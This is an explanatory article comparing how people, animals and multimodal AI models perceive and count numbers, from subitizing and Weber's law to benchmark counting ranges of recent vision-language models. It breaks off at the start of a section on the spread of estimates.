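# How multimodal models handle number in different formats, compared with people and animals

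## How do people, animals and multimodal models take in a number?

Numerical cognition is the study of how people and animals take in quantities, compare them and calculate with them. A fish, a monkey and an adult human can each pick the larger of two groups without counting, but number words, written digits and arithmetic are cultural inventions that every child has to learn. Multimodal models, the AI systems that accept images or sound as well as text, receive numbers both as symbols and as quantities, since a user can type a digit or upload a photograph and ask how many people are in it.

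The number seven can be presented as seven dots on a screen, a typed "7", the typed word "seven", a picture of the digit "7" or a recording of a voice saying "seven". Of these five formats, only the dots show seven items. Psychologists use "numerosity" for the number of items in a set as someone perceives it, without any symbol. The other four formats use a notation, a system of symbols such as digits, number words or the numerals of another script. An input's modality is the channel through which it arrives (text, image or audio).

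The picture of "7" has the same notation as the typed digit and the same modality as the dots, so it is a useful control. If a model reads the pictured digit correctly but gives the wrong number of dots, the problem is not with images as such. Educated adults move easily among all five formats, although notation affects how well they calculate. Researchers still dispute whether the brain converts every format into a single abstract code.

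### Small sets at a glance

In 1871 William Stanley Jevons published a test of himself, in which he judged at a glance how many beans lay in a box. He was never wrong with up to four beans, but his mistakes became more frequent with larger numbers. In 1949 E. L. Kaufman and colleagues named this effect subitizing, from the Latin *subitus*, "sudden". They showed people dots for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to count, and found that people judged up to about six dots quickly, accurately and confidently. Above six, the judgements were slower and less confident. Most later studies put the limit at three or four.

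Much of the later evidence comes from response times. Participants usually see a set of items and name the total as fast as possible, and the experimenter plots the time taken against the number of items. Trick, Enns and Brodeur (1996), in *Life Span Changes in Visual Enumeration*, report that response time typically rises by 40 to 100 milliseconds per item up to three to five items, and by 250 to 300 milliseconds per item beyond that. The change of slope produces an "elbow" in the curve. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, give nearly the same figures, but put the upper end of the steeper range at 350 milliseconds. One earlier experiment found slopes of 66 and 268 milliseconds per item. At those rates, going from two dots to four adds about an eighth of a second, and going from six to eight adds more than half a second.

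Response time can rise even less across small sets of dots. In *Grouping Mechanisms in Numerosity Perception*, people took 0.71, 0.70 and 0.73 seconds to name one, two and three dots, with no significant difference among these times. For sets of four to twelve dots, they averaged about 2 seconds when the dots were ungrouped and 1.58 seconds when they came in equal subgroups, presumably because people could take in each subgroup at a glance and then add or multiply.

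Balakrishnan and Ashby (1991) rigorously tested the two-slope description and found that it did not fit the response times satisfactorily. A gradual curve can look like two straight lines when averaged over many trials, so the elbow alone is weak evidence for two separate mental processes.

Researchers who accept two or more processes disagree about what the fast one is. Mandler and Shebo proposed in 1982 that people recognise patterns: one dot is a point, two make a line, and three usually make a triangle. On this view, people count four to six or seven items mentally and estimate larger numbers. Trick and Pylyshyn explain the fast process by a general feature of vision. In their account, the visual system can attach a pointer to each of a few separate objects before attention comes into play, so that attention can find them later. To name the number of items in a small set, the viewer then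 only has to match the pointers in use to a number word. When there are more items than pointers, the viewer has to reuse the pointers, moving attention from one part of the display to the next.

Trick and colleagues cite a result that favours the pointer theory over the pattern theory. People subitize Os scattered among Xs, because the Os stand out without effort, but not Os among Qs or circles nested inside one another. In those last two displays, attention has to pick out each item, and response time rises steeply with each added item, even when there are only two or three. The pattern theory doesn't explain this difference, because two Os form a line whether they are among Xs or Qs.

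Their own experiment compared 98 people in five age groups, with mean ages from about 6 to 72. Participants pressed one of two keys to say whether a display held *n* dots or *n* + 1. The slope for one to four dots fell through childhood and did not rise again in old age. The slope for six to nine dots was smallest in young adults and larger in children and older adults. Because the two slopes change differently with age, they probably depend on different processes. However, the overall statistical test of that difference was only marginal (p < .08), and the youngest group had nine children.

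### Estimating and counting

People can count or estimate when there are more than a handful of items. A person who sees forty dots for a fifth of a second has no time to count them, and might estimate 35 or 45. Psychologists attribute these estimates to an approximate number system, which works without language and which people are thought to share with many animals.

Under Weber's law, people tell two quantities apart according to their ratio, whatever the absolute difference. Infants already show this at six months, when they can distinguish 8 dots from 16 but not from 12, and 4 sounds from 8 but not from 6. The experimenters controlled for item size, total area, density and similar cues so that infants could rely only on number. People's estimates also show scalar variability, meaning that the spread of repeated estimates grows in proportion to the number estimated. If someone's estimates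 of 10 dots have a standard deviation of 1.5, their estimates of 40 dots should have one of about 6.

When the noise in people's estimates grows in proportion to the number, their accuracy in comparing two numbers depends on the ratio between them. For example, if the standard deviation is always 15% of the true number, a person comparing noisy estimates of two sets will pick the larger of 10 and 11 about 67% of the time, and will do equally well with 100 and 110. They will be right more than 99% of the time with 10 and 20, which differ by ten just as 100 and 110 do. Some theorists describe the same behaviour with a logarithmic mental scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2 and the noise is the same everywhere. For most purposes the two descriptions make the same predictions.

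The second option is to count. In 1978, Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel described the rules a child must follow to count correctly. Each item gets exactly one number word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the size of the set. They added that the procedure works for any kind of item and that it doesn't matter which item comes first.

The principles of counting are simple, but carrying them out takes work. According to Trick and colleagues, a person must move attention deliberately across the display, mentally mark off the items already counted, and keep a running total in memory. People lose their place and skip an item or count it twice. They also forget the total, especially if someone nearby is reciting number words. But counting gives an exact answer and has no built-in upper limit. Forty items take longer to count than seven and leave more room for slips,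 but the procedure is the same.

### Can estimation alone explain the small sets?

Estimates are more precise for smaller numbers, so subitizing might just be estimation of small numbers. We can check this by assuming again that a person's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true number *n*, with a standard deviation of 0.15*n*, and that the person rounds to the nearest whole number. The answer is exact whenever the estimate falls within half an item of *n*, so the chance of an exact answer is the chance that a standard normal variable lies within 0.5/(0.15*n*) of zero.

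| Items shown | Standard deviation | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 7 | 1.05 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 26% |
| 40 | 6.00 | 7% |

People do far better than this with three or four items, making almost no errors. That mismatch is one reason to propose a separate system for small sets.

*Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (Revkin, Piazza and colleagues, 2008) tested whether only ratios matter when people tell numbers apart. If so, telling 10, 20, 30 and 40 apart should be as easy as telling 1, 2, 3 and 4 apart. Eighteen adults named sets of 1 to 8 dots in one task and sets of 10 to 80 dots, in steps of ten, in the other. They knew which numbers could appear in each task. A flickering mask followed the dots, and participants had one second to answer, which ruled out counting. They practised both tasks at length and received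 feedback throughout, because people tend to underestimate large sets without such calibration.

Participants made almost no errors with 1 to 4 dots, but errors rose steeply from 5. In the task with tens, errors were already frequent at 20 and 30. The overall error rates were 21% for the small numbers and 51% for the tens. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean) was 0.05 for the small numbers and 0.23 for the tens, and within the small range it jumped between 4 and 5. Revkin and colleagues measured each participant's precision in a separate comparison task and found an average Weber fraction (the size of the noise relative to the number) of 0.18. With 0.18 instead of 0.15, the table would predict only about 65% exact answers at three and about half at four.

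One possible objection is that everybody has a lifetime of practice at naming three things and almost none at naming thirty, and the practice sessions may not have made up for that. Revkin and colleagues reply that familiarity would not explain the sudden change between four and five, which seems right. They also found no correlation between the size of a participant's subitizing range and their precision on large sets (r = −.03), which is what two independent systems would produce. But with 17 people in that analysis, they could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.4.

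In a 2001 experiment, however, Cordes and colleagues showed people Arabic numerals and had them tap that many times, too fast to count in words. The relative spread of the taps was the same for small and large numbers. The sharp precision for one to four may therefore appear only when people see the items together as a set, which would make it specific to that format rather than general to small numbers.

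Cheyette and Piantadosi (2020), in *A unified account of numerosity perception*, argue that a single system can produce the break. In their account, people need to represent small numbers much more often than large ones. The frequency falls roughly as 1/*n*², so the number seven comes up about 1/49 as often as the number one. A system with limited processing capacity does best on average if it is most precise about the most common numbers.

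Stated formally, let P(*n*) be the probability of needing the number *n*, and let Q(*k*|*n*) be the probability that someone who sees *n* items arrives at the estimate *k*. The best possible Q minimises the average squared error between *n* and *k*, subject to one constraint. The information needed to get from the prior expectation P to the estimate Q, in bits, cannot exceed a limit. The limit is R × *t*, the rate of intake times the viewing time, until it reaches a fixed ceiling B. The solution is

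Q(*k*|*n*) ∝ P(*k*) · exp(−P(*n*)(*n* − *k*)² / λₙ),

where λₙ takes whatever value satisfies the constraint. The exponential part is a bell curve centred on *n*, and its width is proportional to 1/√P(*n*), which is to say proportional to *n*. Scalar variability thus comes out of the derivation without going in as an assumption.

A limit on information would also explain why viewers can represent small sets exactly. Representing *n* with complete certainty takes −log₂ P(*n*) bits. If P falls as 1/*n*², that is about 0.7 bits for one, 2.7 for two, 3.9 for three, 4.7 for four and 6.3 for seven. A viewer limited to a little over 4 bits can represent three exactly and four almost exactly, but seven only approximately.

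Cheyette and Piantadosi tested this online in four experiments with 110 people each, excluding the ten least accurate from each. Participants saw 1 to 15 dots and typed how many there were. Three experiments varied the viewing time from 40 to 640 milliseconds, and the fourth varied the contrast. In the first experiment, the best-fitting ceiling was 4.2 bits, which corresponds to a subitizing range of about four, and the coefficient of variation above that range was 0.17. Individual ceilings ranged from 2.8 bits, enough to subitize two dots, to 5.7 bits, enough for nearly six. The intake rate was 48.6 bits per second, so a 40-millisecond flash supplies less than 2 bits. As this predicts, people made mistakes at that duration even with three or four dots.

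This is good evidence that the limit of four is not a fixed property of human vision, but weaker evidence against a two-system account. The model outperformed the alternatives by wide statistical margins, but these were two versions of plain scalar variability, one with an allowance for viewing time, and neither included a separate mechanism for small numbers. A defender of pointers could also argue that pointers take time to attach, which would predict the same errors at 40 milliseconds.

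The single-system account's prediction for the 10-to-80 task depends on where P comes from. If P reflects a lifetime of experience, ten dots are rare and require more than 7 bits, so people should have trouble with them, as they did. But the participants knew that only eight numbers could appear. If P adapts to the task, the relative frequencies of 10, 20 and 30 are the same as those of 1, 2 and 3, and the account predicts subitizing for tens, which nobody found. The account therefore holds only if a few hundred practice trials do not change P much. That is plausible, but the 2020 experiments did not test it.

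Other work also supports the idea of a shared limit. *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* found that dividing people's attention harms their judgement of small sets as well as large ones, which is evidence against a fast process that runs before attention. Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024) later linked the perception of quantity to the limits of visual memory. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, varied capacity directly, which nobody can do with a person. They trained neural networks to compress and rebuild 50,000 images of 1 to 50 squares, with no information about the number of squares, and gave each network a different limit on how much it could encode. They then tested how well a simple regression could recover the number from the compressed code.

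Networks with more capacity made smaller errors and had smaller Weber fractions, down to 0.11 in the largest network. The networks with the least capacity underestimated large sets, as people do when they see a display very briefly. In the largest network, the error grew steadily with the number of squares. This fits well with what the single-system account says about estimation, but the network did not reproduce a sudden break after four, so the account of small sets remains disputed.

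### Animals

Animals cannot name a number, so experimenters have to infer from their behaviour whether they are responding to number, and rule out everything else that could guide their choices. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to answer sums by tapping a hoof. Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was responding to tiny, unconscious movements that people made as the taps approached the right total. To rule out other cues, modern experiments vary size, area and timing independently of number. If a monkey prefers more pieces of apple even when they add up to less apple, it is probably choosing by number.

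Some of the earliest evidence for scalar variability came from rats. Platt and Johnson trained rats to press a lever a set number of times for food. With a target of 4, the rats pressed between 3 and 7 times, and with a target of 16, between 12 and 24 times. The range of responses grew threefold as the target grew fourfold, which is close to proportional. When researchers changed how fast the rats pressed by making them more or less hungry, the rats still went by the number of presses rather than the time spent pressing.

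Guppies prefer to join the larger of two shoals, so experimenters can test how they judge number by offering two shoals and recording which one they approach. Guppies distinguished numbers up to four. With larger shoals, they succeeded only when one was at least twice the size of the other. University students showed almost the same pattern on a comparable task. Mosquitofish behaved similarly, but their exact range ended at three. These fish seem to have two systems for number, one for small numbers and one for larger ones, despite their very small brains.

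Rhesus macaques learned to touch pictures of one, two, three and four items in ascending order, then applied the rule to larger sets they had not been trained on. Memorising four categories of picture would not easily explain this, because the monkeys had to know, at least roughly, that the new sets were larger and how to order them.

Not every species shows a break at four. New Zealand robins, which store food and raid each other's stores, chose the larger of two caches with no visible change in performance between small and large sets. Some striped field mice distinguished 5 from 6 and even 8 from 9. Squirrel monkeys reached a criterion of 45 correct in 50 successive trials with sets that differed by one item. The ratio limits in infants and guppies therefore apply to particular conditions, and a different species or long training can shift them considerably. Cheyette and Piantadosi would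 attribute the differences between species to visual memory. On their account, an animal with less visual memory should have a smaller exact range, or none.

### People without exact number words

If people need a learned list of counting words to be exact about numbers above four, then people whose language has no such list should be exact only with small sets. The best-known test of this involves the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) asked Pirahã speakers to match sets of familiar objects. The materials included AA batteries, nuts, candy and drawn lines, according to American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?* Accuracy fell sharply above three, but the coefficient of variation stayed constant as the sets grew. This pattern is characteristic of estimation and suggests that the participants understood the task but lacked a means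 of doing it exactly.

Researchers once thought Pirahã had words for one and two and a word for many. Frank, Gibson and colleagues (2008) found that it has no word for any exact quantity, not even one. They presented sets in decreasing as well as increasing order. Science News' *Numbers beyond words* reports that in the decreasing series, speakers used one word for anything from one to six spools of thread, a second for four to ten, and a third for seven to ten. The words are closer to "few", "some" and "more". *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language with exactly twenty number words, translates the three Pirahã terms as "roughly one", "roughly two" and "many".

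Frank and colleagues then repeated the matching tasks. Fourteen adults saw a line of one to ten spools and laid out the same number of balloons, almost always correctly. The same people often failed when they had to remember the quantity. These results suggest that a person can match seven spools exactly without a word for seven, by pairing the objects one at a time, but needs something like a number word to remember how many there were. In a later retest, however, speakers could not consistently match more than three items, even when the items they were matching stayed in plain view. The dispute is about the simplest matching task, not the failures on the memory tasks.

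Results were similar for the Mundurukú, a second Amazonian group, whose language has no words for numbers beyond five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group*, found that Mundurukú speakers could compare and add approximate quantities far larger than any they could name, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. Notation is therefore a large part of what allows people to retain exact quantities above about four and calculate with them, rather than just a label for quantities they already know exactly.

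### How a model gets from an image or a typed digit to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes most such systems as converting images and audio into tokens before a language model processes them. A token is the model's unit of input. In text, it is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits.

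In a typical design, the software first cuts the image into a grid of small square patches. If the image is 336 pixels on each side and each patch is 14, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, a list of numbers that describes its contents. The vision encoder, a neural network, then updates these vectors over many layers, so that each also reflects other parts of the image. Another component converts the results into vectors that the language model accepts. Seven dots may fall in seven patches, or a dot may straddle a border and appear partly in two or four of them. No step assigns one unit to each object the way Trick and Pylyshyn's pointers do. If the model treats the dots as separate items, it learned to do so in training.

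A typed "7" takes a much shorter route. The software looks up the token in a table and retrieves its vector, which is the same every time. The word "seven" has its own entry and a different vector. Longer numbers may occupy one token or several, depending on how the software splits digits. Seven dots can appear in many arrangements, sizes and colours, and the model has to detect what all those images have in common. A picture of "7" passes through the vision encoder like the dots, but the model has to recognise its shape, and the number of patches it covers is irrelevant. In models that accept speech, an audio encoder does for sound what the vision encoder does for images.

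The language model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given an image of seven dots and the question "How many?", it might assign "7" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.2 and "6" slightly less. The software selects a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Standard next-token training penalises a model according to the probability it gave the correct token. If that token is "7", the penalty is the same whether the remaining probability went to "6" or "2", so the objective itself does not encode that six is closer to seven than two is. If a model's wrong answers still cluster around the right one, and spread out as the number of items grows, that pattern must have another source, such as the numbers in the training data or a loss of detail in the vision encoder.

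Much of the evidence about people comes from response times, which are of little use for comparing people with multimodal models. A person needs roughly another quarter of a second for each dot beyond four, but a model does the same amount of computation for three dots as for thirty if the images are the same size. The exception is when the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers therefore have to compare the two mainly by their accuracy at each set size and the spread of their wrong answers.

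## Are models exact only on small sets, as people are at a glance?

In 2024, leading models seemed to be exact only on small sets. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) showed images of 1 to 20 simple objects to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Accuracy was very high for one to five objects and fell sharply from six, which is close to the limit for people who have no time to count. They also asked four image generators to draw between one and ten animals or foods, and had people count the results. The generators had a similar limit, reliably drawing the right number only when it was small.

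Developers have since replaced all these models, and some current ones are exact on far larger sets. The 2024 work still matters because Campbell and colleagues proposed a reason for the limit that would also apply to other models.

### Interference between objects

Their explanation concerns what psychologists call the binding problem. A visual system that has one set of units for colour and another for shape can represent many kinds of object with few units, but it has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. After a brief glimpse of a green square and a red circle, people sometimes report a red square. With more time, they avoid the mistake by attending to one object at a time.

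A separate unit for every combination of colour and shape would remove the problem. But eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 units instead of 16, and nothing the system learned about red triangles would carry over to red squares. Campbell and colleagues argue that models share units between objects because this helps them generalise, and that sharing makes objects in the same image interfere with each other.

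If so, the number of objects should matter only because each extra object adds chances for interference, and two images with the same number of objects could differ in difficulty. The contrast was clearest in visual search, where the models were always right when looking for a green circle among 4 to 50 red ones. When they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. People also find the second kind of search harder, and take longer, as objects are added.

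In the counting task, accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were alike. This fits the theory, since objects with different features compete less for the same units. But the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving the total, so varied features may have helped them keep track of their list, whether or not they also helped the models see the objects. A model can tell from "red star, blue cross, green heart" which objects it has covered, but not from "green circle" written seven times. The prompt also weakens the comparison with human glances, because describing objects one at a time is closer to counting.

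Better evidence for interference comes from a task that involved no counting. Campbell and colleagues had the models list the objects in scenes of 8 to 15, and worked out how many "feature triplets" each scene contained. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. Mixing up their features produces a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets. In a visual puzzle, GPT-4V reported all the features correctly 85% of the time when the objects were in one image and 100% of the time when the same objects were spread over three.

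### People slow down, models make mistakes

People do much better when they have time to count than when they have only a glance. Several of the same researchers made that comparison a year later in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025). They asked people and models to count between one and eight irregular, pointed shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapping by 60% to 80%, and either all one colour or all different colours.

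Each of the four conditions had 100 images for each set size, or 3,200 in all. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL were tested on every image. People judged a fifth of the images. Each person saw 50 of these, and at least ten people judged each one. They were told to count as quickly and accurately as they could. Budny and colleagues also tested three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4), which work through a problem in text before they answer.

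| Percentage correct | People | Direct answers | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One to eight shapes** | | | |
| Separate, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 95.6 |
| Separate, different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Overlapping, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Overlapping, different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 72.1 |
| **Eight shapes only** | | | |
| Separate, one colour | 96.9 | 58.5 | 79.2 |
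| Separate, different colours | 93.8 | 75.0 | 99.3 |
| Overlapping, one colour | 73.5 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Overlapping, different colours | 73.9 | 14.5 | 29.3 |

People took longer as the number of shapes rose, but their accuracy did not fall. With eight overlapping shapes in one colour, they were right slightly more often than their average for one to eight shapes. Overlap did cut their accuracy, from about 98% to about 70%. The models lost accuracy both when shapes overlapped and when there were more of them. With eight overlapping shapes in one colour, fewer than one in ten of their direct answers were right.

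Averaged over all set sizes, reasoning models were about as accurate as people on overlapping shapes of different colours. But with eight shapes the models got only 29% right, far below people, so they must have averaged about 78% with one to seven shapes, compared with about 71% for people.

Budny and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of serial visual processing. A person can look at one shape after another, which takes longer but improves accuracy. A model that writes out its reasoning also works in steps, but in words, so the steps should help mainly when words can pick out each object ("the red one", "the blue one"). The results fit this prediction well. Giving overlapping shapes different colours made the models more accurate but had no reliable effect on people. Reasoning made the models nearly perfect on separate shapes of different colours but did not help with overlapping shapes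 of one colour. With tools for cropping and otherwise manipulating the image, o3 counted every set of eight separate shapes correctly, but only 10% of the sets in which shapes of one colour overlapped.

The paper's most striking statistic, a correlation of −0.97 between people's response times and the models' accuracy in the counting task, is less informative. Both change steadily with the number of shapes, so almost any explanation of the models' errors would predict a similar correlation. The researchers also found correlations of −0.73 in a task with geometric figures and −0.88 in one with rotated letters. Those tasks don't involve counting, so the models' difficulty is probably not specific to number.

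Models may fail on overlapping shapes because they register the outlines but cannot step through them, as Budny and colleagues propose. Or the vision encoder may never separate the outlines, in which case extra steps would not help. Accuracy scores cannot distinguish these causes, so studies such as *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) try to identify the stage at which counting fails.

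### Counting ranges from 3 to 150

Recent models differ so much that they no longer share a single limit. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on black dots against a white background. They mainly studied what happens when a model can mark each item, but they also asked for direct answers, meaning a single number with no visible working. All nine were at ceiling for up to four dots.

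To compare the models on larger sets, Jia and colleagues calculated each model's counting range (R80), the largest set size up to which a smoothed curve of its exact accuracy stays at or above 80%. The smoothing assumes that larger sets are never easier than smaller ones, so where a model scores higher on a larger set, the method averages its scores at neighbouring set sizes until the curve no longer rises.

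Suppose a model sees 12 images at each set size and gets 12 right with five dots, 9 with six, 11 with seven and 6 with eight. Accuracy rises from 75% at six to 92% at seven, so the method pools the two sizes and scores both at 83% (20 out of 24). Accuracy at eight is 50%, so R80 is 7. Without pooling, the low score at six would have reduced R80 to 5.

The intervals in the table come from resampling the images at each set size many times and recalculating the range each time. The last column applies the same 80% rule to the accuracies that Jia and colleagues report for photographs of 2 to 10 objects.

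| Model | R80, dots | 95% interval | R80, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100–200 | 10 or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 50–200 | 10 or more |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 6–50 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 4–9 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 3–12 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 6–9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 6–7 | 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 6–15 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 3–20 | 6 |

The figure of 3 for Grok 4.20 is probably too low. To save money, Jia and colleagues tested it and three other models on only some of the set sizes, with four plain dot images at each, so a single mistake lowered accuracy at that size to 75%. On the 50 dot images that all nine models were given, Grok 4.20 was right 66% of the time, the fourth-best result, while GPT-5 mini was right 48% of the time despite its nominal range of 7.

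The figure of 150 has a different weakness, which is that the only set sizes above 60 dots were 80, 100, 120, 150 and 200, with six images at each. A model that estimated about 150 and tended to give round numbers would answer "150" and get full credit. This is plausible because *GeoScope* (2026), a paper on questions about satellite images, cites evidence that models tend to give round numbers such as 5 and 10. Images with 147 or 153 dots would show whether the model was counting exactly or rounding an estimate. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to mark each dot in arrays of up to 60, it missed only about 2 in 100, so it can at least tell the dots apart.

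Round numbers may also raise the weaker models' scores. Qwen3-VL-8B has a range of 6, yet it got 139 of the 216 plain dot images right. Even if it made no mistakes up to six, it must have been exactly right on about 47% of the images with 7 to 60 dots. By the earlier calculation, estimation alone would give 37% at seven and 7% at forty. Either the model is much more precise than that calculation assumes, or it benefits because every set size above ten except 12 is a multiple of five.

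### Why photographs shorten the range

Most models count exactly over a shorter range in photographs than in dot images. With four objects in a photograph, the nine models scored between 60% and 90%, so they reach ceiling accuracy up to four only with dots. In photographs of 8 to 80 objects, their exact accuracy ranged from 11% to 52%, and even the two strongest models got only about 20% right when there were more than 60 objects. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 70% with 8 to 15 objects, so its exact range for photographs is probably closer to 10 than 150.

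Photographs add difficulties that have little to do with number. Objects hide one another, vary in size and run off the edge of the picture, and the model has to determine what counts as one object. Gemini 3.7 Flash made no errors when answering directly on dot images with touching dots, tiny dots or dots of another colour to ignore, so crowding alone does not seem to be the problem. Its accuracy on small sets also doesn't depend much on the total. It scored 95% on photographs of two objects, 85% on four and 85% on ten, which suggests that particular pictures caused the errors.

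Limited image detail explains some of the loss of accuracy. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B at several resolutions. When the limit on the longer side of the image rose from 512 to 2,048 pixels, the model's average error in counting visible items fell from 28% to 19% of the true number. Raising the limit to 4,096 pixels did not reduce the error further. Jia and colleagues used photographs of 8 to 80 objects that were originally only 384 pixels high.

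The newest models also have trouble with photographs. Lu and colleagues collected scenes with mirrors and glass and asked how many instances of a target were visible, including reflections. These scenes are harder than most because they require deciding which reflections to include. The correct answer averaged about 11. GPT-6 Astra, at its strongest reasoning setting, was off by 3.0 on average, and Gemini 3.7 Flash by 2.7. Five people who answered the same questions were off by 0.04.

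GPT-6 Astra also had the best counting score of the eight models tested in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It answered 27.5% of the counting questions correctly in at least one of three tries, whereas three human annotators had each answered every question correctly. Su and colleagues had removed questions that were already easy for models, so this score is weak evidence of how often the model miscounts in ordinary use. Neither benchmark included a Claude or Gemini 4 model.

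The evidence from counting symbols on technical drawings is more mixed. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (2026) reports that counting becomes clearly harder at 6 to 10 symbols, where Gemini 3.8 Flash was right only 51.8% of the time. But CountDraw-9B, a smaller model trained for this task, scored 49.4% at 6 to 10 symbols and 55.9% above 10, an improvement that a simple limit on set size would not produce.

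### Is a direct answer the same as a glance?

In experiments on people, a brief display or a short response time rules out counting. A direct answer from a model does not, because many current models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. The model can draw on the image again as it generates each token.

Jia and colleagues set reasoning effort to low, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still used a median of 480 hidden tokens per answer. With 150 dots, its median was 3,146, or about 21 tokens per dot. Grok 4.20 used a median of 1,894 across all images. For models like these, exact answers on large sets are a poor comparison with subitizing, because people can also count 150 dots correctly if they have enough time.

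The researchers therefore repeated the test with reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it. GPT-5 mini's range fell from 7 to 2, and its accuracy across all the dot images and photographs fell by 9.4 percentage points, so much of its apparent small-set ability depended on hidden reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's range fell from 7 to 4. This is weaker evidence because 4 lies within the original interval of 4 to 9, and the model's overall accuracy on dots rose from 53% to 60%. Gemini 3.7 Flash could not run without reasoning. At its lowest setting, it still used about 500 tokens and had a range of 120.

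The two Qwen models used no hidden tokens in the original test, so their direct answers are the best available counterpart to a human glance. Their ranges were 6 and 7. The human limit of about four is based on a stricter standard, almost perfect accuracy, so it is not directly comparable. The error rates that Revkin and colleagues reported imply that people were wrong about 42% of the time, on average, with five to eight dots. By the 80% rule, people's range would probably have been 4 or 5.

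Without reasoning, the available estimates of the models' exact range are 2, 4, 6 and 7. Claude Sonnet 5, which used hidden tokens in only 10% of its direct answers, may reach 20, though its interval starts at 6. People vary too, and Cheyette and Piantadosi's estimates for individuals ran from two to nearly six. The models' results are scattered around the human limit, but there are too few models to show that they share a limit. *Counting Circuits* (2026) also found some evidence of a break in the same place inside a model, where the internal states for one to four dots form separate clusters and those for larger numbers overlap.

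The number of hidden tokens a model uses could serve as a measure of response time, which models otherwise lack. If a model used about the same number of tokens for one to four dots and then more for each extra dot, its token curve would have an elbow like the one in human response times. Jia and colleagues report medians for all images together and for large sets, which do not show whether such an elbow exists.

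### Are small numbers simply more common in the training data?

A model could also be good at small numbers because it has had more practice with them. Pictures and captions of two dogs are presumably much more common than those of nine, so a model would have many more chances to learn what two looks like. This imbalance could also teach the model to fall back on familiar numbers when it is uncertain about an image.

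Indirect evidence suggests that models have learned a bias towards certain numbers. *CountVideoBench* (2026) had 20 volunteers and a range of models count objects in ten frames from each of 104 videos. People were exactly right 90.8% of the time, and the best models 26.9%. When people made mistakes, their answers spread almost evenly around the true number, whereas the models' answers clustered on certain values. People had unlimited viewing time, which makes the accuracy comparison less fair but does not obviously explain the clustering. Still, this clustering does not show that training frequency produced the advantage for small sets.

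The frequency of a number cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Budny and colleagues, reasoning models counted eight shapes correctly 99% of the time in one condition and 9% in another. Campbell and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on the variety of the objects as well as their number. Pictures of eight separate, coloured objects may be more common than pictures of eight overlapping silhouettes, but if the explanation is extended to the frequency of kinds of picture, it becomes hard to test, because any difficult image can count as a rare one.

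Counting ranges also vary widely between models, which this explanation doesn't easily account for if the models learned from broadly similar web data. But developers rarely publish their training data, and some may have added artificial dot images with known totals, in which sets of 100 can be made as common as sets of three.

Accuracy on individual numbers does not settle the question either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% on photographs of seven objects but 100% on photographs of eight, nine and ten, and Flash-Lite also did better with eight or nine than with seven. If larger numbers are rarer, frequency alone would make the models less accurate on them. But there were only 10 or 20 photographs for each number, and the models saw many of the same ones, so a few difficult photographs of seven objects could explain the lower scores.

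Even if frequency explained the models' advantage on small sets, it might not set them apart from people, because Cheyette and Piantadosi's account of human subitizing also depends on frequency. Training copies of the same model on images that differ only in how often each number appears would help separate frequency from limited capacity. If making seven as common as two extended the exact range to seven, frequency would be an important cause. If the range stayed at four or five, interference between objects or some other limit on capacity would be the better explanation.

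## Do models misjudge larger sets in the way people and animals do?

Two systems can be wrong equally often on sets of ten but make different kinds of error. One might estimate, saying "nine" after a glance at ten dots, while the other guesses "six" whatever the picture contains. Estimates by people and animals vary more as the number grows, often fall short for large sets, and shift with the size, density and total area of the items. People's estimates also cluster on round numbers. A model with something like the approximate number system should show these features for any kind of object. So far, models show some of them, but not consistently.

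### Does the spread grow with the number?

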